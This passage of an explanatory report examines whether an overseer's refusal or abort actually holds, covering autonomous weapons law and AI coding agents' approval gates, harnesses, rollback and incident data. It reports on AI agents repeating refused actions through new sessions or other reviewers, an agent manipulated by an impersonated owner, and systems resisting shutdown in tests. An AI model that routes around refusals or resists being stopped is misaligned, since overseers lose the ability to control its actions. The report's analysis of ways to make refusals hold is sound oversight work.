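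An abort may also have no effect on the artillery battery that has received the lorry's position. A refusal binds other units only if somebody enters it in a record that those units check. US targeting staff keep two such records. The no-strike list contains objects that the law or the rules of engagement protect, and the restricted target list contains valid targets that units may attack only under certain conditions, such as at certain times. The lists correspond roughly to lasting and temporary objections. They suit hospitals and bridges better than a vehicle that a sensor detected ten minutes ago, so the operator would need a quick way to add the lorry.

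### Vetoes that nobody used

In the best-documented failures of supervised weapons, the people in charge did not object. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because its descent matched the very broad criteria programmed for such missiles. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

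The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The case strongly supports the value of delay, since a short hold would probably have prevented the attack without a permanent veto.

In April 2003, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The system showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The launchers were on standby, which kept them from firing, until an officer ordered them to "ready" to prepare for a possible engagement. Because the system was in automatic mode, it then fired. Standby acted as a hold in this case, but the officer lifted it without realising that nothing else was preventing a launch. A timed hold would create the same danger every time it expired.

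The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles during the main fighting, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. At those numbers, a system that mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. A crew that has learned to trust the system would find that hard to believe, because it correctly identifies 99.99 per cent of the friendly aircraft it detects.

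In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied automated and autonomous features in 28 air-defence systems. They argued that decades of automation had left operators with a small role that is often impossible to perform well. Operators may not understand how the system reached its conclusion, may lack an adequate picture of the situation, and may have no time to deliberate. Because the study combines a catalogue of systems with an analysis of past disasters, it can show a pattern but not how often operators fail.

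Experiments can measure deference more directly, though under artificial conditions. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge were most likely to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the results are weak evidence of how often a trained crew would miss a bad match.

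All this evidence is about whether a supervisor will object in time. None of it shows how often a weapon attacks after a supervisor has objected, which is what its operator most needs to know.

### Cancelling and suspending an attack

The law of war recognizes suspending an attack as an alternative to canceling it. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified, requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

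The treaty doesn't specify when suspension is enough, but a sensible guide is whether the objection is temporary or lasting. Suspension is enough for a temporary objection, such as the family walking past the launcher, but not for a lasting one, such as the timber lorry. An operator who can only suspend an attack can therefore carry out part of the duty by herself and needs someone else for the rest.

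A delay can also prevent an attack altogether. If a launcher drives into a tunnel while the operator waits for the family to pass, her suspension has had the same effect as a cancellation. Commanders know this risk, and it is the usual argument against waiting. It also means that a supervisor who is confident in her judgment can sometimes use the power to postpone an attack to stop it entirely, by choosing when to suspend it.

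A fixed target, such as a bridge, a depot or a lorry with a flat tyre, will still be there when the hold ends, and the munition can attack it as easily as before. Holding the attack therefore delays the strike but hardly changes its probability.

A target may also become civilian while the attack is on hold. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the strike. An attack on the bus would be lawful when somebody put it on hold but unlawful when the weapon resumed it. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because these are much less likely to have become civilian by the time of the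 strike. This limit would make expiring holds less dangerous, but it would not help when the sensors mistake a lorry for a launcher.

### The American directive

US policy comes closer than the five-level scale to addressing what happens after an interruption. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must complete engagements within a time frame and area consistent with their commanders' and operators' intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or seek operator input before continuing.

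That last requirement could stop a munition from resuming an attack that an operator has aborted. The operator who calls off an attack at 14:05 has made her intention clear, and a munition that resumes by itself does so without seeking further input. The manufacturer can answer that the commander's intention counts too, and that he launched the munition to find and destroy launchers. He did not intend to destroy a timber lorry, but the munition has not identified its target as one. The directive would settle the case more clearly if it required new consent before an attack on any target that an operator had rejected.

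The directive also requires no additional senior review for operator-supervised weapons that protect bases and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, although it requires this review for most other autonomous weapons. Like Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for Iron Dome, this allows less human involvement when a threat leaves little time to respond.

### A text by consensus

The main international negotiations on autonomous weapons have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. A group of governmental experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work on "elements" of a possible instrument. They worked from a draft that the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on.

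The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025 draft) said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to ensure that the weapons and their effects complied with international law. States were to provide it through measures including a responsible chain of command and limits on target types, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements. The system was not to significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. States were also to ensure that weapons could be "deactivated in a timely manner", could destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves, or both.

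The deactivation clause comes closest to giving the operator the power to prevent an attack. An operator who could switch off the munition for the rest of its flight would save the lorry, but would also lose any lawful targets the munition might have found. The words "and/or", however, would let a state choose a self-destruct mechanism and give the operator no switch. The clause also did not specify how long a deactivated weapon had to stay inactive, and it applied to the whole weapon, not to a single attack that the operator wanted to forbid.

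Limits on duration and on the number of engagements could also strengthen a weak veto indirectly. A limit on duration reduces the number of times the weapon can return. If the munition could search for only half an hour after 14:05, the operator would need three successful aborts instead of five, and her chance of saving the lorry would rise from 77 to 86 per cent. A limit on engagements could do more. If the munition were allowed one engagement and the interrupted attack counted, it would need human authorisation before attacking again. The benefit depends on whether an aborted attack counts, which is the issue in the manufacturer's earlier argument about separate engagements.

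If the ban on self-modification means a weapon may not change its own targets, it also may not remove the lorry from its list unless the operator's abort counts as a human instruction to do so. A sensible rule would treat the abort as such an instruction.

By the last week of talks, which began on 31 August 2026, the chair had proposed deleting the reference to the number of engagements. The ICRC, Nigeria and Norway asked to restore it, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Norway said that limiting the number of engagements before "some kind of reauthorization" was a very practical way to keep a weapon's effects in line with its commanders' intentions. Denmark welcomed the deletion. The ICRC also wanted to keep the deactivation measure, noting that it required users to be able to switch a weapon off, not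 to do so in every case. China preferred to require deactivation and self-destruction capabilities only "as needed".

In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the same meeting, Human Rights Watch also urged states to keep the power to deactivate or neutralise a weapon. The chair had suggested changing the phrase to "control and human judgment", and Human Rights Watch asked states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Pakistan objected to the new order because it might suggest that a machine could control itself. Israel supported the new order because, in its view, the old phrase could lead people to think that humans had to keep controlling a weapon while it operated.

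### The capacity to act on a judgment

The sharpest disagreement was over an Irish proposal that addressed the operator's problem more closely than the deactivation clause did. It would have required people to judge whether using a weapon was lawful and to remain able to put that judgment into effect "throughout the operation of the system". An operator who judges that the lorry is civilian, but whose abort expires after twelve minutes, can do this for only part of the operation.

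Singapore replied that the wording implied constant human control, which would contradict autonomy. It gave the example of an air-defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, when a person could hardly intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon reaches a point after which no person can abort the attack, though software on board an autonomous weapon might still be able to. Finland wanted to delete the words "throughout the operation of the system".

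Norway supported a version of the Irish proposal but offered a narrower reading. On that reading, a person must be able to apply their judgment to the weapon whenever the law requires that judgment, and nobody would have to watch the weapon continuously. Norway also thought that a judgment before activation would not always be enough, because the duty of constant care may require people to reassess an attack when circumstances change.

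Norway's reading answers most of Singapore's objection, because the law can't require a reassessment that nobody has time to make. It also fits the lorry case, where the operator had time to reassess the target but could not make her decision permanent.

Pakistan usefully distinguished between care, which is a standard of conduct, and capacity, which is an ability to act. A commander who prepared carefully would satisfy a rule that required only care, even if the weapon then allowed no one to intervene. If the rule required capacity, inspectors would also have to examine the weapon. They could abort an attack in a test and see what the weapon did next.

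The ICRC took a position between the two camps. It agreed that the law of war does not necessarily demand direct human control over a weapon, but held that existing rules require control over the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation that follows the talks, describes how the chair had moved the control wording from the part on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. Israel denied that control was a rule in its own right and regarded the proposed measures as optional tools. On the ICRC's approach, an abort matters for its effect on the people and objects below, so it achieves little if the lorry is destroyed twelve minutes later.

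### What the group adopted

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair later said that it includes a requirement for control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, an account of how people exercise that control, and measures to support it (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting). The phrase "control and human judgment" had therefore replaced "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States were still changing the text in the final hours, so the earlier drafts are better evidence of what they disagreed about than of the precise duties they accepted.

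On that last day, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated its understanding that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood the elements to create no new legal obligations. On this understanding, a state could accept the whole text without changing what its weapons do after an abort.

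Critics thought the group had conceded too much. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had made far-reaching last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. One of these, on manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons, was removed the day before adoption. Human Rights Watch, in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), called the final report "significantly watered down" but saw room for stronger action in November. The wording had been getting weaker for some time. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event during the final week whose title referred to "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

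Russia welcomed the report but drew a different conclusion from it. It told the preparatory meeting that human control was important for compliance with the law, but that each state should decide on the forms and methods. The state that buys a weapon would then decide how long an abort lasts.

### The Review Conference

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to continue talks for two more years, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). The expert group is to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was still open, Anews reported. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately, and noted that 163 states had supported such negotiations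 in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty quickly, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a rule. States that want an operator's refusal to last have until 2028 to write that into the instrument, and they will need the agreement of governments that have already objected to much weaker wording.

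## What approval and refusal achieve with AI agents

A company can make a refusal last by changing the software around its agent, without an international agreement. The right change depends on what happens at an approval gate, so it helps to follow the engineer's refusal on Monday step by step.

### Inside an approval gate

A coding agent consists of a language model that works out what to do next and an ordinary program that carries it out. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) call that program the harness. It handles the agent's credentials (the passwords and keys for other systems) and contains the approval gates, retry rules and any saved checkpoints. Perez points out that a model asked to send an email only produces a request. No email is sent until the program that holds the email account acts on that request.

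On Monday, the run goes like this:

1. The harness gives the model its task, a list of tools and a record of the work so far.
2. The model produces a request to delete the old customer database.
3. The harness checks the request against its permission rules and finds that it needs a person's consent.
4. The harness pauses the run and shows the request to the engineer.
5. She answers. If she approves, the harness deletes the database and reports the result to the model. If she refuses, it leaves the database alone and reports the refusal.
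6. The model reads the report and works out what to do next.

The refusal completely blocks the request at step five, but at step six it is only one more piece of information for the model. Nannini and colleagues describe agents as adjusting their plans after feedback, which may mean retrying, changing their approach or referring the matter to someone else.

After the refusal, the agent still has the goal of cutting storage costs and the same permissions, and its plan may still depend on the saving from the deletion. The record of the refusal may not last as long as these do. Zhu and Cai warn against treating the text of a conversation, a stored task and lasting authority as if they all persisted in the same way. If the harness keeps the refusal only in Monday's conversation and the company starts a new one on Tuesday, the agent will still have its task and credentials but no record of the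 engineer's refusal.

### Making a refusal last

The engineer can do more than refuse. The table compares her options, assuming that the agent's task stays open.

| What she does on Monday | The same request on Tuesday | Another action that would destroy the records | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the request | Goes to the next reviewer | Goes ahead if it needs no consent | The refusal covers one request |
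| Records the refusal where the harness checks it | The harness blocks it | The harness blocks it only if the record covers it | The block may outlast her reason |
| Changes the task to exclude customer records | Less likely | Less likely | The model may misapply the change |
| Withdraws the agent's power to delete or alter the records | Fails | Fails, unless another account can do it | The agent can't make harmless changes either |

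A recorded refusal works best if it describes the effect she objects to, as the seven-year rule does. A harness can easily block an exact command, but a person or another system must judge which other actions would break a rule about effects.

Changing the task removes the agent's reason to propose the deletion but still relies on the model to comply. Perez writes that an instruction, however firmly worded, is only one of the considerations that affect what the model does. Withdrawing access works whatever the model does, because the harness or the database rejects the request. Nannini and colleagues list enforcing limits on an agent's privileges outside the model among the main challenges for firms that must comply with European law.

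A refusal also needs protection from people who have no right to lift it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. If a message saying "the engineer has changed her mind" is enough to reopen the deletion, anyone who can message the agent can undo the refusal. The harness should require the person lifting a refusal to log in, and should check that she has the authority to lift it.

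The company might combine these measures by withdrawing access at once, adding the seven-year rule to the task, and recording the reason so that the next engineer knows when to restore access. If the engineer objected only because a backup was running, the company should record that the refusal ends when the backup does.

### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Users grew tired of the prompts and stopped paying close attention to what they approved, a problem known as approval fatigue. They could avoid the prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do, but they had to configure each new capability. They could also turn off every prompt, which Anthropic considers unsafe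 in most situations.

Users approve 97 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The company suggests that manual review can become habitual, though it adds that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate alone can't show whether the reviewers are any good. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous and reviewers refuse 30. Careful reviewers might refuse all 10 dangerous requests and 20 harmless ones, while careless reviewers who refused 30 at random would usually let all 10 dangerous requests through. Both groups approve 97 per cent. The approval rate also doesn't show how a second reviewer would treat a request the first has refused, since such requests are presumably more doubtful than average.

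Auto mode, which lets the agent work for longer without asking, is now the default on several of Anthropic's plans. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and that users of auto mode on its business plans submit about 25 per cent more code changes. Those users chose auto mode, so some of the difference may be due to the users themselves. The safety comparison with manual review is more relevant here, but it comes from Anthropic, which sells the product.

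An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, found people moving away from step-by-step approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Blockchain News reports that this share rises to over 40 per cent by about 750 sessions, and that new users interrupt the agent in about 5 per cent of turns, compared with about 9 per cent for experienced users. Experienced users therefore approve less and interrupt more, a shift from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight.

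*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted in The Greek Courier, notes that manual approval was the default, so part of this change may simply reflect the time some users took to set the product up as they wanted. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions may mean that staff had less to correct or that they were watching less closely. An intervention is also not always a veto, since a user may interrupt to add a detail or suggest a better method.

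### What reviewing does to the reviewer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that reviews other people's research, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision needs. An agent's user has her own work to finish and must also judge each proposed action as an expert would, keep track of a many-step plan and foresee side effects. The agent produces material faster than she can read it, so she takes shortcuts. In one study they cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

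They connect this with an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when most needed. They also warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. For example, if developers train a model on approvals that tired users gave without reading, it may learn that the approved actions were good.

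The proposed remedies include deliberate friction in the software, training in recognising fatigue, and rotating reviewers to keep them attentive. Rotation has a side effect when an agent can repeat a refused request. The next reviewer may be more alert, but unless the software shows her the earlier refusal and the reason for it, she will consider the request as if it were new.

### Whether stepping in changes the result

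A supervisor can object at the right moment and still fail to change how the task ends. Canale and Soulis (2026) measured this in *ReplayRCA* by replaying agents' work, with AI models rather than people as supervisors.

The agents worked in a simulated online shop, where they handled refunds, product recalls and stock. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor saw the agent's work so far and the proposed action. The supervisor could let the action proceed or, at most once per run, replace it with another. It didn't know whether the run would fail.

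To score a replacement action, Canale and Soulis restored the shop to its state just before the agent's original action, substituted the replacement, and let the same agent continue by itself. They did this five times, then did the same with the original action. The difference between the two success rates is the effect of the intervention. They needed the comparison because an agent sometimes recovers by itself on a second try, and a supervisor shouldn't get credit for that.

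Five supervisors watched 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure:

| Supervisor | Failing runs in which it stepped in | Effect on success in failing runs | False alarms in 25 good runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 points | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 points | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 points | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 points | 8 |
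| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 points | 3 |

The supervisors intervened in almost every failing run, but even the best raised the success rate by less than half. This effect resembles outcome control, but the success rate measures whether the whole task ends correctly, while outcome control concerns whether a given action ever happens.

GPT-6.1 Sol, the weakest live supervisor, did better when it saw the same 62 runs afterwards and knew that they had failed. Its corrections then raised success by 45.2 points, 14.5 more than when it supervised live. In live supervision it tended to step in early, and 81 per cent of its interventions told the agent to read something, such as a policy or an order. Canale and Soulis suggest that it did worse live because this left the later decision to the agent, which could repeat its mistake. They did not test this explanation directly. Across all the after-the-fact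 corrections, making the agent read something worked nearly as well as redoing the faulty step, so it is not a bad correction in itself.

An engineer who refuses a deletion and tells the agent to check the retention rules is in a similar position to GPT-6.1 Sol. Her intervention works only if the agent finds the right rule and applies it when the question comes up again.

Interventions can help an agent, but they can also do harm. In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email. Nine models rewrote the email, and with seven of the rewrites the agent succeeded in all five replays, compared with one in five without a correction. Another model changed a refund from €2.66 to €12.26, and the agent then failed every time, although it would have succeeded in three of five replays without the change.

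The study used one simulated shop and small worker models that made unintentional mistakes. Most of the differences between supervisors could be due to chance. The study tested replacement, which gives the agent something else to do, so it can't show what a plain "no" would achieve.

### What happens to a refused action later

Neither the approval figures nor ReplayRCA measures how often an agent later carries out an action that somebody refused. Anthropic's figures cover the answers to prompts but not what happened after a request was refused. In ReplayRCA, nobody refuses an action outright, and the supervisor can intervene only once.

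ReplayRCA contains some indirect evidence that agents repeat themselves. While collecting their test cases, Canale and Soulis recorded 124 clean failures and gave the agent two more attempts at each task. In 78 cases, or 63 per cent, it failed at least once more. This supports the worry that an agent given the same task will often go wrong again, though the mistake may be different each time.

A developer could use its logs to measure how often an effect that a reviewer refused to allow happens anyway. For each refused request, it would record the effect the reviewer wanted to avoid and check whether that effect occurred before the task closed. It would then need to separate cases in which a later reviewer knew of the refusal and had a good reason to reverse it from cases in which the later reviewer didn't know of it or nobody consented. At a refusal rate of 3 per cent, 10,000 approval prompts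 would yield about 300 refusals. If the agent later carried out 30 of those actions, the developer could estimate the rate at 10 per cent, give or take about 3.5 percentage points.

### Holding only the steps that depend on the dispute

A pause that stops the whole run puts pressure on the reviewer, because the rest of the job waits for her answer. One way to reduce the pressure is to hold only the steps that depend on the disputed action.

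Suppose the agent plans to compress old logs, move images to cheaper storage, delete the customer database, close the server that hosts it, cancel the backup contract, and report the total saving. The harness marks the deletion as disputed, then marks every step that depends on it, directly or through other steps. The agent can still compress the logs and move the images, but it has to wait before closing the server, cancelling the backup contract, or reporting the total.

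Besides checking what each step needs, the harness must hold any step that would by itself cause the disputed result or make it harder to undo, even if the plan lists that step as unrelated. For example, closing the server would destroy the database, and cancelling the backup might remove the only other copy.

The difficulty is knowing which steps depend on which. The agent's own plan may be unreliable, as the experience of the developers who took plans at face value shows. Records of which files and accounts each step reads or changes are better evidence, but they don't cover dependencies outside the software, such as a colleague's promise to the finance department of a certain saving.

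The harness also has to choose a safe moment to pause. Perez compares this with a chemical plant, where shutting a valve abruptly can cause the release that operators want to prevent. The law therefore requires trained operators to shut the plant down in a safe and orderly way. If the agent is halfway through moving the images, the harness may need to let it finish the current file before stopping. The harness must also deal with tasks the agent has already scheduled and instructions it has sent, since these may run while the agent is paused.

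If holding three or four steps costs much less than holding six, the company can afford to hold them longer. That gives people more time to find out about the seven-year rule, but the next reviewer can still release every held step at once.

### Going back to an earlier state

Rollback means restoring a system to the state it was in before an action. It would let the company reverse a deletion that somebody should have refused, but only if there is a copy from before the deletion in which the records are undamaged. If the agent has been removing a few records each night for a month, the company needs to know when that began before it can choose a copy.

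ReplayRCA shows how much a complete rollback requires. To return a simulated shop to an earlier moment, Canale and Soulis reran every recorded action from the start and checked that the shop gave exactly the same response each time. They could do this because the simulation always behaved the same way. A real shop can't take back an email that a customer has read. In much of the work that Zhu and Cai reviewed, researchers had tested recovery only in settings they could reset, and Perez notes that many deployed agents lack rollback altogether.

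Restoring a copy also loses whatever happened after the copy was made. If the company returns the whole system to Monday morning, it recovers the customer records but loses Tuesday's orders. A separate copy of the customer records database would avoid this, which is a reason to make one before each risky step instead of relying on a general backup.

Rollback also leaves the agent with the same task, so the agent may propose the deletion again after it has been undone. When Canale and Soulis restored the 62 failing runs and replayed the agent's original action, the agent recovered in only 3.5 per cent of replays on average. They had chosen runs that failed consistently, so the figure does not represent agents in general, but it illustrates why the company should change the agent's task or permissions before restarting it.

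### Incidents in which nothing stopped the system

Perez had two language models from rival companies independently classify some 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. After he excluded cases in which AI was incidental, 1,213 remained. In 972 of them, or about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system while the harm was happening.

In 2016, a security robot collided with a small child at a shopping centre in California, then continued its patrol once the path was clear. The shopping centre withdrew its robots within days, but Perez doesn't count this as a stop because the harm was already complete.

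Something stopped the system in 241 incidents. Companies withdrew or suspended it in 76 of these, government agencies ordered it to stop in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or other infrastructure providers cut it off in 34. A technical mechanism inside the system stopped it in only 32. The total includes temporary measures, such as California's 2021 suspension of a driverless testing permit.

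Where nothing stopped the system, Perez asked whether anything could have. He judged that a stop was available but unused in 340 cases, and possible but not in place in 632. Of those 632 cases, 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority for a stop and 126 lacked the technology. The pattern was different for agents, the systems that pursued a goal over several steps with little supervision. They accounted for only 120 of the 1,213 incidents, and in 35 of these a stop was possible but not in place. Thirty of those 35 lacked the technology.

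The 80 per cent figure doesn't measure how often people fail to stop AI systems, because the database collects things that went wrong. If an engineer refuses a deletion and nothing more happens, there is no incident to report. The database does include near misses, but successful interventions are less likely to attract attention. Half of the incidents date from 2024 or later, and the database favours visible harms such as fake videos.

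The coding is also uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of cases, but they would have agreed in roughly 63 per cent by chance, because "nothing" was the usual answer. They agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60 per cent. Perez settled their disagreements under rules he had fixed in advance. He also checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed, and changed the coding of five. The split between legal and technical gaps is the least reliable result, because he treated most harms from AI-generated content as legal gaps by convention.

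Perez also sets out six scenarios in which a stop fails. Five of them involve ordinary failures:

| Scenario | Why the stop fails | Would a longer-lasting refusal help? |
|---|---|---|
| A financial agent sells investments faster than its owner can read the confirmations | The sales are over before she can react | Only if she can refuse before the first sale |
| An agent lets an oven overheat while only a child is present | The child has no account and there is no manual switch | No, because the child can't refuse at all |
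| An agent diverts power from desalination plants | The plants take days to recover after the agent halts | Only if somebody refuses before the plants fail |
| An assistant drifts from its task one reasonable step at a time | No single step seems to justify a stop | Yes, if the refusal covers the pattern |
| A pilot continues an unstable landing approach | He doesn't use the power he has | No |

In the remaining scenario, the system itself resists being stopped, so controls that the agent cannot change should enforce a refusal. Researchers have seen this resistance in controlled tests, but Perez found it in only two of his incidents.

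Making refusals last would solve only part of the problem, because in most of these scenarios the person who notices the danger lacks the time, access or will to object. Drift is the scenario closest to the database case, and there is some evidence that software can detect it early. In one study that Perez cites, a monitor caught about 95 per cent of violations, on average almost four steps before they happened.

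### Who may start the agent again

A stop lasts only until someone or something restarts the system, and the law barely regulates when that may happen. Of the forty instruments that Perez surveyed, only three contain binding provisions on stopping an AI system in operation: the EU AI Act, a Korean law on information technology and Vietnam's law on AI. Besides the "stop" button in Article 14, the EU Act requires companies that use high-risk systems to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, but it does not specify the conditions for resuming. Perez adds that none of the frontier developers' safety frameworks provides for halting a model that is already running.

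When Fable 5 returned after its suspension in June, its developer and the government had to work out the conditions as they went along. An engineer who refuses a deletion can't expect her company to work out conditions each time. The company may handle thousands of requests a day, so it needs a general rule.

A rule could keep a disputed action blocked until a named person lifts the refusal. That person would have to see the original reason for the refusal and state what has changed, such as a finished backup or a legal duty that has ended. If nobody responded, the action would stay blocked while the rest of the job continued. The agent could make its case again, but only to someone who knew about the earlier refusal.
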